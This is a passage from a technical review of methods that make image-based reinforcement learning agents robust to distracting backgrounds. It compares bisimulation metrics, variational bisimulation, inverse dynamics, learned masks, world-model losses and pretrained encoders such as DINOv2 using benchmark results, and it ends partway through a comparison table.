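In the coin game with $c = 0.9$, an image with the coin one step away is 0.1 from the end of the game, because stepping right gives a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The distance between one step away and two steps away is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two images of the same state, whether red or cyan. Their rewards are equal and their next images again show the same state, so the formula gives $D \le 0.9D$, which is possible only if $D = 0$. Luo and colleagues proved that the distance is also zero between images of the same state with different moving backgrounds, if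 the backgrounds evolve independently of the agent. An encoder whose distances matched this metric would therefore ignore the background but still separate states that differ in their rewards or futures.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

The maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous, as motor forces are. In 2020, Pablo Samuel Castro proposed a metric that considers only the actions a given policy $\pi$ takes:

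$$d^\pi(s_i, s_j) = \big|r^\pi_i - r^\pi_j\big| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid s_i),\, P^\pi(\cdot \mid s_j);\, d^\pi\big) ,$$

where $r^\pi_i$ is the policy's expected reward in state $s_i$. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a training method for encoders, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and stores the image, action, reward and next image.
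2. It draws a batch of stored steps and pairs each with another step from the batch at random.
3. SAC updates the policy and the critic, and the critic's loss also updates the encoder.
4. The encoder takes a gradient step on the metric loss below.
5. A dynamics model learns to predict the next representation from the present one and the action.

The metric loss compares the distance between two representations with the distance that the formula prescribes:

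$$J(\phi) = \Big( \|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2 .$$

The dynamics model $\hat P$ outputs a normal distribution, and $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, has a simple formula for normal distributions. The bars mean that no gradient flows through those representations, so the last two terms act as a fixed target. If two representations are 5 apart, their rewards are 0.2 and 0.5, and their predicted successors are 4 apart, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is $0.3 + 3.96 = 4.26$. Because this is less than 5, the gradient pulls the two representations closer together.

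Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots in front of plain backgrounds, drifting coloured circles and natural videos, with ten runs per setting. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing its images generally did best. With videos, DBC did substantially better than methods based on reconstruction or contrastive losses. They also trained an agent with circles and tested it on videos without further training, and took its scores as evidence that it had learned to ignore backgrounds in general.

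In a simulated motorway task with 20 other vehicles, agents trained with DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next output. DeepMDP's crashes were less violent than DBC's. Each method had only three runs.

### What the metric can miss

A small distance under Castro's metric guarantees that two states have similar values, but not that they call for similar actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In one state the left button gives a reward of 1, in another the right button gives a reward of 1, and a third button gives no reward in either. A policy that presses the rewarded button half the time has an expected reward of ½ in both states. If the states' futures are also equivalent, the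 distance between them is zero. An encoder that obeys the metric then merges the two states, and no policy built on it can press the rewarded button every time in both.

Their remedy is to average the reward difference over pairs of actions, instead of taking the difference between the two average rewards. This puts the two states at least ½ apart. But it also puts two images of the same state ½ apart, because the formula draws the two actions independently and they often earn different rewards. The remedy therefore loses the property that made bisimulation attractive for removing distractors, except when the policy always takes the same action in the same state. MICo, an earlier behavioural distance, has the same drawback.

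The policy-dependent metric can also preserve a distractor. If an agent goes right on red backgrounds and left on cyan ones, images of the same state on the two backgrounds lead to different rewards under that policy. The metric separates these images, so the loss trains the encoder to keep the colour. Luo and colleagues show that even an optimal policy can cause this. For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 0.9 now is as good as a reward of 1 on the next step, but a policy that chooses between them based on the background produces different immediate rewards.

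Sparse rewards cause a more basic problem. Write the metric with a weight $c_R$ on rewards and $c_T < 1$ on futures, and let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states. The formula gives $D \le c_R\,\Delta r + c_T D$, and hence

$$D \le \frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\Delta r ,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the largest difference in expected reward. If the agent hasn't yet found any reward, $\Delta r$ is zero and so is every distance. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image then has a perfect metric loss. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, identified this collapse in DBC, along with the opposite failure, in which representations grow very large because nothing limits their size.

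They limited the size of the representations and added two signals that don't depend on the task's reward. One is a bonus for reaching situations that the dynamics model predicts badly. The other trains the encoder to support predictions of the agent's own actions. The bonus is risky with visual distractors because a background video can also be hard to predict.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, sort images into groups by their bisimulation distance to a set of learned prototypes. They require each batch to spread evenly over the groups, so the encoder can't collapse by putting every image into one. But without reward differences, the metric still gives little guidance on which images belong together.

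*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recent fix with a similar limit. It replaces observed rewards with samples from a network that predicts them with some random spread, and proves that the expected largest distance then stays above zero even where all rewards are zero. But random spread separates any two images, including two images of the same state. With standard deviation $\sigma$, two independent samples with the same mean differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ on average, whether the images differ in the robot's pose or only in the wallpaper. Any useful guidance must therefore come from the predicted means. These are trained on rewards summed over several steps, so once the agent has found a reward, they can separate states near it from states far from it.

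### How much the metric itself contributes

Methods based on behavioural metrics usually include other changes too. DBC trains a dynamics model, and later methods normalise the encoder's output or train the encoder to predict its own next output (self-prediction). Luo and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these changes by comparing five metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and noise. The metric methods were DBC, DBC with Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's size limit, MICo, RAP and SimSR.

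Twenty of the tasks used measurements of the robot's body instead of images, mixed with up to 128 irrelevant random numbers. In the hardest version, a random matrix scrambled the measurements and the noise together. The other 14 tasks used images whose background was plain, random noise in every pixel, or a still photograph or video in greyscale or colour. Each image-based combination had five runs of about 2 million steps.

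SimSR did best on most tasks with measurements, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. DBC was consistently the weakest of the seven methods, while SAC and DeepMDP, which have no metric loss, were strong on both kinds of task. Greyscale videos were not much harder than a plain background for SAC and DeepMDP, and SAC lost little of its return even on unseen greyscale videos, so the greyscale tests in earlier studies were easier than they looked. Pixel noise was the hardest condition, and colour videos caused a larger drop than greyscale ones when the test videos were new.

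On six of the tasks with measurements, Luo and colleagues then added layer normalisation, which rescales the encoder's output for each input to a standard mean and spread. The table shows their returns averaged over those tasks.

| Method | Metric loss | Self-prediction | Without layer normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
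| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with size limit | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR, which already scales its representations to length 1, gained nothing from added normalisation. With normalisation, DeepMDP more than doubled its return and caught up with SimSR without using a metric. On the harder of two tasks in which a simulated finger turns a hinged object to a target, DeepMDP's return rose from 168 to 926. Much of SimSR's success also came from self-prediction. On tasks with images, all the encoders already had normalisation, and removing it caused a large drop for every method.

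Returns can't isolate the metric loss's effect on the encoder, because a better policy also collects different data. Luo and colleagues therefore had a SAC agent with its own encoder collect the data, and trained a second encoder on it using only the metric loss. They scored the second encoder with the denoising factor, which compares how much its output changes with a new distractor and with a new situation. Encoders trained this way removed some noise, but generally less than an encoder trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the results further.

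This is strong evidence that the metric isn't what makes these methods robust, but it comes from six tasks whose inputs were measurements and random noise, with the same kind of noise in training and testing. Separating a robot from a street scene is a different problem, and Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the isolated experiment on images. They also tested approximations of policy-dependent metrics, so the result doesn't show whether an encoder that matched the original metric, which takes a maximum over actions, would do better.

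### Variational bisimulation

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, drop the distance altogether. Their method, VIBES, trains an encoder that turns the history of images and actions into a representation $z_t$. It then compares two predictions of the next representation. One comes from a dynamics model that receives only the present representation and action. The other comes from a second network, the adversary, that receives the whole history $h$, images included. The method maximises

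$$\mathbb E \sum_t \left[ \log \frac{\hat p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{\hat p_{\mathrm{adv}}(z_t \mid h_{t-1})} + \log \hat p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t) \right] .$$

The second term favors representations that predict reward. With an ideal adversary, the first term averages zero if the current representation contains everything in the history that helps predict the next representation, and is negative otherwise. Suppose an encoder records how far a ball is from a cup but not the ball's speed. The adversary can work out the speed from earlier images and so predict the next distance better. The resulting penalty trains the encoder to record speed too.

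Freed and colleagues proved that if some encoder can make both predictions exact and the training data cover all histories and actions, every optimum of the objective yields a bisimulation. They note that this doesn't guarantee invariance. An encoder that keeps the entire history, including the background, also satisfies the objective, and the relation in which every history is equivalent only to itself is a valid bisimulation. The pressure to drop the background comes from a limit on how much information each representation can carry. Each representation has length 1, and the encoder then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. This noise also prevents the encoder from ever meeting the theorem's condition exactly.

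The objective doesn't solve the problem of sparse reward either. While every reward is zero, an encoder with a constant output predicts the reward and its own next output as well as any adversary could.

Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with ten other methods on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with moving distractions and background videos not seen in training. The table gives average returns for VIBES, two altered versions of it and three of the other methods after 500,000 steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over five runs.

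| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation method | 599 ± 58 |
| VIBES trained to reconstruct images | 417 ± 49 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 |

The adversary adds 95 points, mostly on the tasks of catching a ball in a cup and spinning an object with a finger. Without it, the encoder learns by predicting rewards and its own next output through the narrow channel, much as DeepMDP does, and this alone matched the best earlier method. That fits Luo and colleagues' finding that prediction accounts for most of the improvement. Removing image reconstruction produced the largest single gain, from 417 to 606.

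Freed and colleagues also measured how much background information the encoder keeps. They trained a robot arm to lift a cube in front of 88 indoor scenes, then found each image's nearest neighbours from other episodes in the encoder's representation. With VIBES, 8 per cent of neighbours shared the image's background, compared with 41 per cent for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored the scene would score about 1 per cent. DreamerV3 still received slightly more reward, 607 against 562, though the difference was within the variation between runs. The results were similar on a second task, turning a tap. The more invariant encoder did not produce a better policy here, perhaps because the agents saw scenes from the same pool of 88 throughout. It did allow a smaller network, with 3.3 million learned parameters instead of 10.5 million.

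### Invariant values in place of invariant representations

An invariant encoder is more than a good policy needs. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023), in *VIBR*, argue that training should require only the value estimates to be invariant, which leaves the encoder free to represent the background if later layers cancel it. Their method renders each state in $K$ different ways, called views. For every pair of views $k$ and $l$, the critic's estimate from view $k$ must match a target computed from view $l$:

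$$\mathcal L_{kl} = \big( Q(o^k_t, a_t) - r_t - \gamma\, Q(o^l_{t+1}, a') \big)^2 ,$$

where the policy chooses $a'$. The total loss is the average of $\mathcal L_{kl}$ over all pairs plus $\beta$ times its variance. The variance term discourages the critic from fitting an easy view at the expense of a hard one. Errors of 0, 0, 2 and 2 have the same average as four errors of 1, but only the uneven set pays the extra penalty. SVEA also trains the critic on two versions of each image, but computes every target from the unaltered one.

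Dupuis and colleagues trained VIBR and competing methods on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, giving every method one clean view and one moderately distracted view of each state. All methods did about equally well on clean images. Across four levels of distraction, VIBR scored 65 per cent higher than the best competitor, and its relative drop from clean to distracted images was 54 per cent smaller. Without the variance term, VIBR still did much better than DrQ, so a large part of the gain came from matching estimates across views.

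One competing method, which penalised differences between the encoder's outputs for the two views, performed as well as the others on clean images but failed under distraction. This result is weaker evidence against invariant representations than it appears, because Dupuis and colleagues matched the encoder's raw outputs without the small additional networks that SODA uses for the same purpose. SODA works well, and Dupuis and colleagues acknowledge that such a network is known to help.

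DBC was the best competitor in these tests, although Luo and colleagues ranked it last and it averaged 68 in Freed and colleagues' table. Dupuis and colleagues gave DBC a clean view of every state alongside the distracted one, which may explain part of the difference. VIBR also needs both views, so it suits training in a simulator, where rendering a state twice is easy.

### Predicting the agent's own actions

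An inverse dynamics objective trains the encoder so that a second network $f$ can tell from two observations which action the agent took between them:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ID}} = \big\| a_t - f\big(\phi(o_t),\, \phi(o_{t+1})\big) \big\|^2 .$$

A robot's action affects how its joints move but not the video playing behind it. The video therefore doesn't help identify the action, so an encoder trained to identify it can drop the video. This objective needs no reward, so Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added it for tasks with sparse rewards.

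But the encoder can also drop things that matter to the task if the agent can't affect them. When a robot arm has to reach a target, for example, its movements don't change the target's position. Freed and colleagues suspect that many methods neglect such targets, which would explain why only VIBES and its version without the adversary solved the reaching task in their tests.

Which features an encoder keeps when it is trained to predict actions depends on the policy that chose those actions. If an expert always moves towards the target, the target's position helps to predict the action, so the objective encourages the encoder to keep it. Likewise, if the recorded agent went right whenever the background was red, the objective encourages the encoder to keep the background colour.

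Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues compared inverse dynamics with other objectives for offline learning, where an agent learns only from recordings, in *DMC-VB* (2024). Their recordings cover three walking or running robots and seven mazes for a four-legged robot, with a million steps in each dataset. For the walking and running tasks, they added still or moving backgrounds and changes of colour and camera. They trained an encoder on the recordings, froze it, and then trained a policy on top by behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. The baseline used behaviour cloning to train the encoder and policy together.

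Plain behaviour cloning was the best method overall. Inverse dynamics matched it on the walking and running tasks but did worse in the mazes. Encoders trained to predict their own next output or to reconstruct the image generally did worse than both, as did DINO, a network pretrained on photographs. To see what the encoders had kept, Ortiz and colleagues trained decoders to recover the image and the robot's state from the frozen representations. Behaviour cloning and inverse dynamics gave the worst reconstructions of images with distractors and the best of the state. Their encoders had discarded the background and the robot's colour, though neither method's loss included a term for invariance.

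These recordings suit behaviour cloning unusually well. The agents that produced them had learned from the robot's state and never saw an image, so their actions can't depend on the background. Each image is paired with a target action that is already invariant, as in distillation from a teacher that ignores distractors. The distractors also varied during training, and the test distractors were new samples of the same kinds. An agent that learns from reward has no such targets, so invariance objectives might still help it. The experiments also didn't test bisimulation, or inverse dynamics as an extra loss alongside behaviour cloning. When the distractors moved, even the best policies fell well short of policies trained on the state, so copying good actions didn't remove the problem.

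The ranking also changed when expert recordings were scarce. With only 20 expert episodes, pretraining the encoder on a large set of mediocre recordings raised the policy's return, especially with distractors. Inverse dynamics and behaviour cloning worked about equally well for pretraining. In mazes where the target was hidden in the recordings, pretraining helped again, but behaviour cloning worked better than inverse dynamics.

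## Does it help to mask the image, model the world selectively or start from a pretrained encoder?

Keeping a distractor out of a policy's input prevents the policy from reacting to it. A mask can darken the background before the image enters the encoder, a world model can leave the background out of its predictions, and an encoder pretrained on photographs may already respond only weakly to the background. All three methods use knowledge from outside the task, and they fail when that knowledge doesn't suit the task.

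### Learning a mask from the critic's errors

*MaDi* adds a network, the Masker, in front of SAC's encoder. For each pixel $i$ of a frame, the Masker outputs a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The encoder receives the pixel's colour $o_i$ multiplied by this number, $x_i = m_i o_i$, which is black when $m_i = 0$. The Masker has about 10,000 parameters, 0.2 per cent of the agent's total.

Nobody labels the relevant pixels. The critic's loss $\mathcal L_Q$ trains the Masker along with the critic and the encoder, and by the chain rule

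$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_Q}{\partial m_i} = o_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal L_Q}{\partial x_i} .$$

If darkening a pixel makes the value estimates worse, gradient descent brightens it again. Darkening a background pixel reduces the critic's error only if the pixel has been adding to it. Suppose a pixel's colour varies around its average with variance $\sigma^2$ while the correct value estimate stays the same. The mask multiplies the pixel by $m$, and the critic gives the result a weight $w$. Once the critic has allowed for the average colour, the pixel adds $w^2 m^2 \sigma^2$ to the expected squared error. The gradient with respect to $m$ is $2w^2 m \sigma^2$, so training lowers $m$ and darkens the pixel. If the background never changes, $\sigma$ is zero and so is the gradient.

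MaDi creates the variation with random overlays and trains its critic on original and overlaid images, as SVEA does. The researchers trained agents on clean images for six control-suite tasks, with five runs each, and tested them with video filling the whole background.

| Agent | Masker | Overlays | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 175 |
| MaDi without overlays | yes | no | 183 |
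| SVEA | no | yes | 481 |
| MaDi | yes | yes | 664 |

The Masker in *MaDi* needs no loss of its own, but it barely helped without the photographs in the overlays. The paper's statement that reward alone is enough to learn precise masks is therefore true only with respect to the loss function.

The gain over SVEA is large but uneven. The score for catching a ball in a cup rose from 327 to 758, but the score for walking fell from 526 to 504. The formula doesn't explain the gain, because the critic could remove the same error by reducing $w$ to zero.

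The researchers also tested a real robot arm that had a camera on its tip and had to move towards a red circle on a monitor. They trained it with a clean screen and then played videos behind the circle. The table gives the reward per step near the end of an episode.

| Agent | Clean screen | Videos | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.38 | 0.32 | 23% |
| RAD | 1.32 | 0.24 | 18% |
| SVEA | 1.18 | 0.47 | 40% |
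| MaDi | 1.95 | 0.74 | 38% |

MaDi earned the most reward on both screens, but it kept about the same share of its reward as SVEA did. On this robot, the Masker may have helped mainly by making the arm better at the task.

### Masks computed from depth

The Masker works from the same image as the rest of the agent, distractors included, so an unfamiliar background can cause errors in its mask too. In one example from a cube-lifting task, *DeGuV* reports that MaDi's mask left 76 per cent of the image visible under mild changes of appearance and 54 per cent under strong ones.

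DeGuV computes its mask from a depth image, which records each pixel's distance from the camera, and applies it to the colour image. Repainting a table doesn't change its distance, and DeGuV's mask left 16 per cent of the image visible in both cases. The critic's loss also trains this mask. The mask network's last layer can output exactly zero, which removes a pixel.

The researchers trained agents on four simulated robot-arm tasks and tested them with new textures, colours and brightness at three levels of difficulty. On average, DeGuV kept 82.5 per cent of its training return and MaDi kept 45.7 per cent. At the hardest level of the lifting task, DeGuV's score fell from 444 in training to 227, and MaDi's fell from 365 to 23. Each method had only three runs.

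DeGuV had a depth sensor that the other agents lacked, and the mask's outline can add information about an object's shape to the colour image. DeGuV also has a contrastive loss that MaDi lacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing distractors.

These tests suit depth masks because they change only how surfaces look. The red circle and the video in MaDi's experiment are on the same monitor, at the same distance, so a depth mask couldn't keep one and remove the other. Real depth cameras are also noisy. DeGuV ran on a real arm with filtered depth images, but the evidence is masked images and a demonstration video, with no success rate.

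### The cost of reconstructing every pixel

A world model is a network that predicts how the representation and the reward will change after each action. The agent can then plan or practise on predicted futures, which reduces the real experience it needs. DreamerV3 trains its world model partly by reconstructing the camera image from the representation. The reconstruction loss adds up the errors of all pixels, so if a robot covers 5 per cent of the image, the other 95 per cent dominates the loss even if it matters little to the task.

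Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built a test to expose this weakness. They placed one of 2,500 grids of coloured squares behind the robot, chosen by the time step (625 values) and a coarse reading of the previous action (four values). The background was intricate and useless for the task but entirely predictable, so a world model could lower its loss by learning it. DreamerV3 reproduced the grids accurately but failed to reproduce the cheetah robot running in front of them.

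| Agent | Cheetah, plain background | Cheetah, predictable grids |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 (no world model) | 736 | 565 |
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 40 |
| Task Informed Abstractions | 774 | 200 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 7 |
| Policy-Shaped Prediction | 712 | 383 |

DreamerPro doesn't reconstruct images, yet its score fell even further than DreamerV3's, so dropping reconstruction is not enough when the background is easy to predict. Task Informed Abstractions and Denoised MDP are meant to separate relevant from irrelevant parts of the scene, but they rely on assumptions about how distractors behave, which can fail when the background responds to the agent's actions.

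### Weighting the loss by what the policy uses

Policy-Shaped Prediction, Hutson and colleagues' own method, keeps DreamerV3's reconstruction but changes how much each pixel counts:

1. It adds the components of the policy's average action into one number $a$ and computes the sensitivity $|\partial a/\partial x_i|$ for each pixel.
2. Segment Anything, a pretrained model that divides pictures into objects, splits the image into segments. Each pixel receives the average sensitivity of its segment, because the sensitivities of single pixels are noisy.
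3. It rescales these weights to an average of 1, which gives $W'_i$, and mixes in a uniform weight: $W''_i = 0.9\,W'_i + 0.1$.
4. It multiplies each pixel's reconstruction error by $W''_i$.

If the robot covers 5 per cent of the image and the policy is 20 times as sensitive to robot pixels as to background pixels, the robot's share of the total weight rises from 5 to 47 per cent. The uniform part of the weighting matters early on, when the policy is poor and its sensitivities mean little.

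The method also trains a small network to predict the previous action from the encoder's output, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. The encoder doesn't need to represent the action because the world model receives it separately. An inverse dynamics objective does the reverse, and in this test it would reward the encoder for keeping the grids because they help identify the action.

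Much of the gain on the cheetah task came from this addition. In front of the grids, the agent scored 158 without either part, 231 with only the weighting, 324 with only the action-guessing network and 383 with both. The grids depend on the previous action, so the test favours a method that removes information about that action. With ordinary driving videos, the full method still beat DreamerV3, scoring 409 against 244 for the cheetah and 418 against 174 for a hopping robot. DrQ-v2, which has no world model, scored 364 and 781 on the same tasks. Hutson and colleagues point out that DrQ-v2's encoder learns as part of the policy, so no separate objective rewards it for modelling the background. All of these figures come from three runs.

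The weights preserve whatever the current policy responds to. If the policy has learned to go right on red backgrounds, the background receives a high weight and the world model keeps it. Adding up the action's components can also hide a pixel's influence. If a pixel raises the force on one joint and lowers it equally on another, the sum doesn't change, so the pixel's sensitivity is zero.

The method also depends on the segmentation model finding the right objects. When Hutson and colleagues used the smallest version of the newer SAM 2, the hopping robot's score with driving videos fell from 418 to 187. They think the small model failed to separate the platform from the greyscale video behind it. With the large version, the robot scored 465. Scores varied widely between runs, but the pattern fits this explanation. The agent needs the segmentation model only during training, so a slow model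 doesn't slow down the finished policy.

### Keeping predictions consistent

TD-MPC2 plans with a world model that never reconstructs images, but it did badly in Park and colleagues' tests with new distractions. Park and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar background shifts the output of such an agent's encoder, and that the dynamics model then feeds this error into its predictions. If each predicted step multiplied the error by 1.5, the error would more than triple in three steps.

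Their method, VIGOR, trains the world model to predict the same future from clean and altered images. It shifts half of the images in each batch slightly, and both shifts and overlays the other half. From the resulting representations, the dynamics model predicts $H$ steps ahead using the recorded actions. The main loss, leaving out a factor that discounts later steps, is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DC}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big\| \hat z_{t+h} - z^{w}_{t+h} \big\|^2 ,$$

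where $\hat z_{t+h}$ is the predicted representation and $z^w_{t+h}$ is the encoding of the real image at that step, altered only by a small shift. No gradient flows through the target. A second loss pulls together the encodings of weakly and strongly altered versions of one frame.

Park and colleagues removed each loss in turn on two control-suite tasks and two robot-arm tasks:

| Version | Control suite | Robot arm |
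|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 823 | 238 |
| Without the encoder loss | 770 | 211 |
| Without the prediction loss | 734 | 111 |
| Without either | 627 | 79 |

The prediction loss matters most on the robot arm, where the distractions are more severe. Overlaying every image instead of half lowered the scores to 516 and 189, so the model also needs some images without strong alterations.

VIGOR's average return across all tasks was higher than the best competitor's, an augmentation method without a world model, by 3.4 per cent on the control suite and 43.6 per cent on the robot arm. The robot-arm advantage depends heavily on the best episodes. Averaging only the middle half of the scores reduces it to 16 per cent (58.7 against 50.5), and the confidence intervals overlap. VIGOR also improved DreamerV3 on both benchmarks, so it works with more than one kind of world model.

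VIGOR doesn't need depth or segmentation. Its outside knowledge comes from the choice of image alterations. Park and colleagues say this choice hardly matters, because the method also worked with random convolution and with an alteration that removes some of the image's spatial frequencies. However, VIGOR did better with overlays than with random convolution, and it still struggled when the camera rotated, which none of these alterations imitates.

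### Encoders trained on photographs

Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the encoder with part of a ResNet, an image network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze it and trained only the layers above it, using DrQ-v2 with strong augmentation. With video across the whole background, this method, PIE-G, averaged 593 over six control-suite tasks, against 408 for SVEA. Most of the gain came from walking, catching a ball and spinning an object. With video only in the sky, the results were mixed. For example, PIE-G scored 587 on swinging up a pole, against 782 for SVEA.

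Yuan and colleagues also measured invariance in the encoder. They compared the normalised features of two images that showed the walking robot in the same pose on different backgrounds, and the average difference was 50.9 per cent smaller with PIE-G than with SVEA. Their measure doesn't compare this difference with the one between two poses, whereas Luo and colleagues' denoising factor does.

The choice of layer suggests that a robot should ignore only some of what a classifier learns to ignore. Under new colours, the walking robot scored 884 with features from the second of the ResNet's four blocks and 306 with features from the last. The last block helps to name objects, and a dog has the same label whether it sits or runs, but a walking robot's policy needs the positions of its legs.

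The pretraining images matter too. With full-screen videos as distractors, the walking robot scored 600 with an encoder trained on ImageNet and 615 with one trained on captioned pictures from the internet. It scored 441 with an encoder trained on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos, perhaps because the camera views the robot from the side.

PIE-G's results also aren't strictly zero-shot. Its normalisation layers rescale features using averages computed from the test images, so the encoder adapts slightly to the new scene even though its weights stay fixed. Yuan and colleagues found that this improved scores in the hardest tests.

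### Does DINOv2 ignore the background?

More recent work often uses DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million images without labels. *GIRL* (Hiremath, 2026) adds it to a DreamerV3-style world model. A frozen DINOv2 turns each image into a summary vector, which a learned layer reduces to 128 numbers, $c_t$. The world model uses $c_t$ to help predict the next representation. GIRL also trains a small network $f$ to recover $c_t$ from the world model's representation $z_t$, with the loss $\|f(z_t) - c_t\|^2$.

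In GIRL, Hiremath argues that the background barely affects $c_t$, because DINOv2's output changes far less when the background changes than when the robot's posture does. Hiremath calls this difference empirical but reports no measurements of it, and supports it with a 2021 paper by Caron and colleagues that predates DINOv2.

The experiments measure return instead. On three tasks with natural pictures behind the robot, GIRL had a normalised score of 0.76. The score fell to 0.65 without DINOv2's information and to 0.63 with an encoder of the same size trained on the task's own images. This suggests that pretraining helps, but doesn't show that it does so by removing the background. The paper's text also gives the gap between 0.76 and 0.63 as 0.19 rather than 0.13, and elsewhere it presents a reduction of 0.00 as a benefit, which looks like an unfilled placeholder.

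Even a perfectly invariant $c_t$ wouldn't make GIRL's representation $z_t$ invariant. The loss requires $z_t$ to contain the information in $c_t$ but doesn't exclude other information, and GIRL still reconstructs the image, which it can do more accurately if $z_t$ includes the background.

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that DINOv2 features are invariant to the background. In the features for an image of a ball in a maze, the direction of greatest variation mostly encoded the background and layout. DINO-WM, a world model built on frozen DINOv2 features, got substantially worse at navigating when the background changed. These results show that using DINOv2 doesn't guarantee invariance, but they don't refute Hiremath's claim, because they concern features of individual image patches and GIRL uses the summary vector. Toso and colleagues responded by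 training a bisimulation encoder on top of DINOv2.

*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) reports the most controlled test. Each agent learned to find an object, such as a bed, in one simulated house. The researchers then changed the house's appearance but kept its floor plan, the positions of its objects and the agent's starting points. The table gives success rates averaged over five houses, with five runs in each. "All changes" covers surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter.

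| Agent | Training house | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| PPO with frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| PPO with frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| PPO with frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

DINOv2 helped both kinds of agent, but MAE and I-JEPA, which also learned from unlabelled images, helped PPO much less. Pretraining was most useful when the change resembled variation found in web images, such as the many designs of beds. Replacing only the goal object with another of its type cut plain PPO's success from 0.94 to 0.58, while every agent with a frozen encoder stayed at 0.82 or above. New walls, floors and ceilings alone still reduced success to 0.72 for PPO with DINOv2 and 0.89 for TD-MPC2 with DINOv2. Srivastava and colleagues tested only one repainting per house, and its effect varied widely. Averaged over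 all agents, success fell from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another.

### Freezing the encoder or training it further

A frozen encoder can't pick up false cues from the training scene, but it can't learn missing details either. Yuan and colleagues found that continuing to train PIE-G's encoder lowered the walking robot's score with full-screen videos from 600 to 455. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports the opposite effect on LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks. Freezing DINOv2 reduced the success rate from 97.0 to 77.2 per cent, slightly below the 78.1 per cent of an encoder trained from scratch. The frozen features also carried much less information about the correct action. The two results are compatible, since Yuan and colleagues tested unfamiliar backgrounds and the LIBERO figures measure how well a policy performs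 the tasks themselves.

Studies of world models disagree as well. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that pretrained encoders neither sped up learning nor improved generalisation. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agents in that study had already trained with the kinds of change used in the test. They put DINOv2 and CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, into DreamerV3 and tested it under changes that never occurred in training, such as a new table texture for a robot arm or fog and darkness for a self-driving car. Under severe changes, the pretrained encoders did much better than one trained from scratch. Training only the last quarter of the encoder's layers, at a tenth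 of the usual learning rate, gave the best average performance under the most extreme changes. The evidence for this last result is modest, with three runs per encoder, but it fits the pattern in the other experiments, where fully frozen encoders missed detail and fully retrained ones were less robust.

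## Which approach holds up best in comparison?

When agents train on clean images and first encounter distractors at test time, strong data augmentation has performed best, especially when combined with a loss that keeps the network's predictions consistent. This ranking doesn't include distillation, which researchers have tested mainly on other benchmarks.

### Nine methods on one test

RL-ViGen, a benchmark that Zhecheng Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, tests agents under new visual conditions after they have trained on clean images. Park and colleagues followed its rules to compare VIGOR with eight other methods. On the control suite, they changed one property of the scene at a time: the colour of the robot or background, the video behind the robot, the camera position, or the light's position, colour or movement. On the robot arm, each test scene combined several changes. The table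 gives average returns over ten runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Protection against distractors | Control suite | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | small shifts | 626 (619–634) | 41 (39–43) |
| SVEA | strong alterations for the critic | 726 (721–731) | 83 (79–87) |
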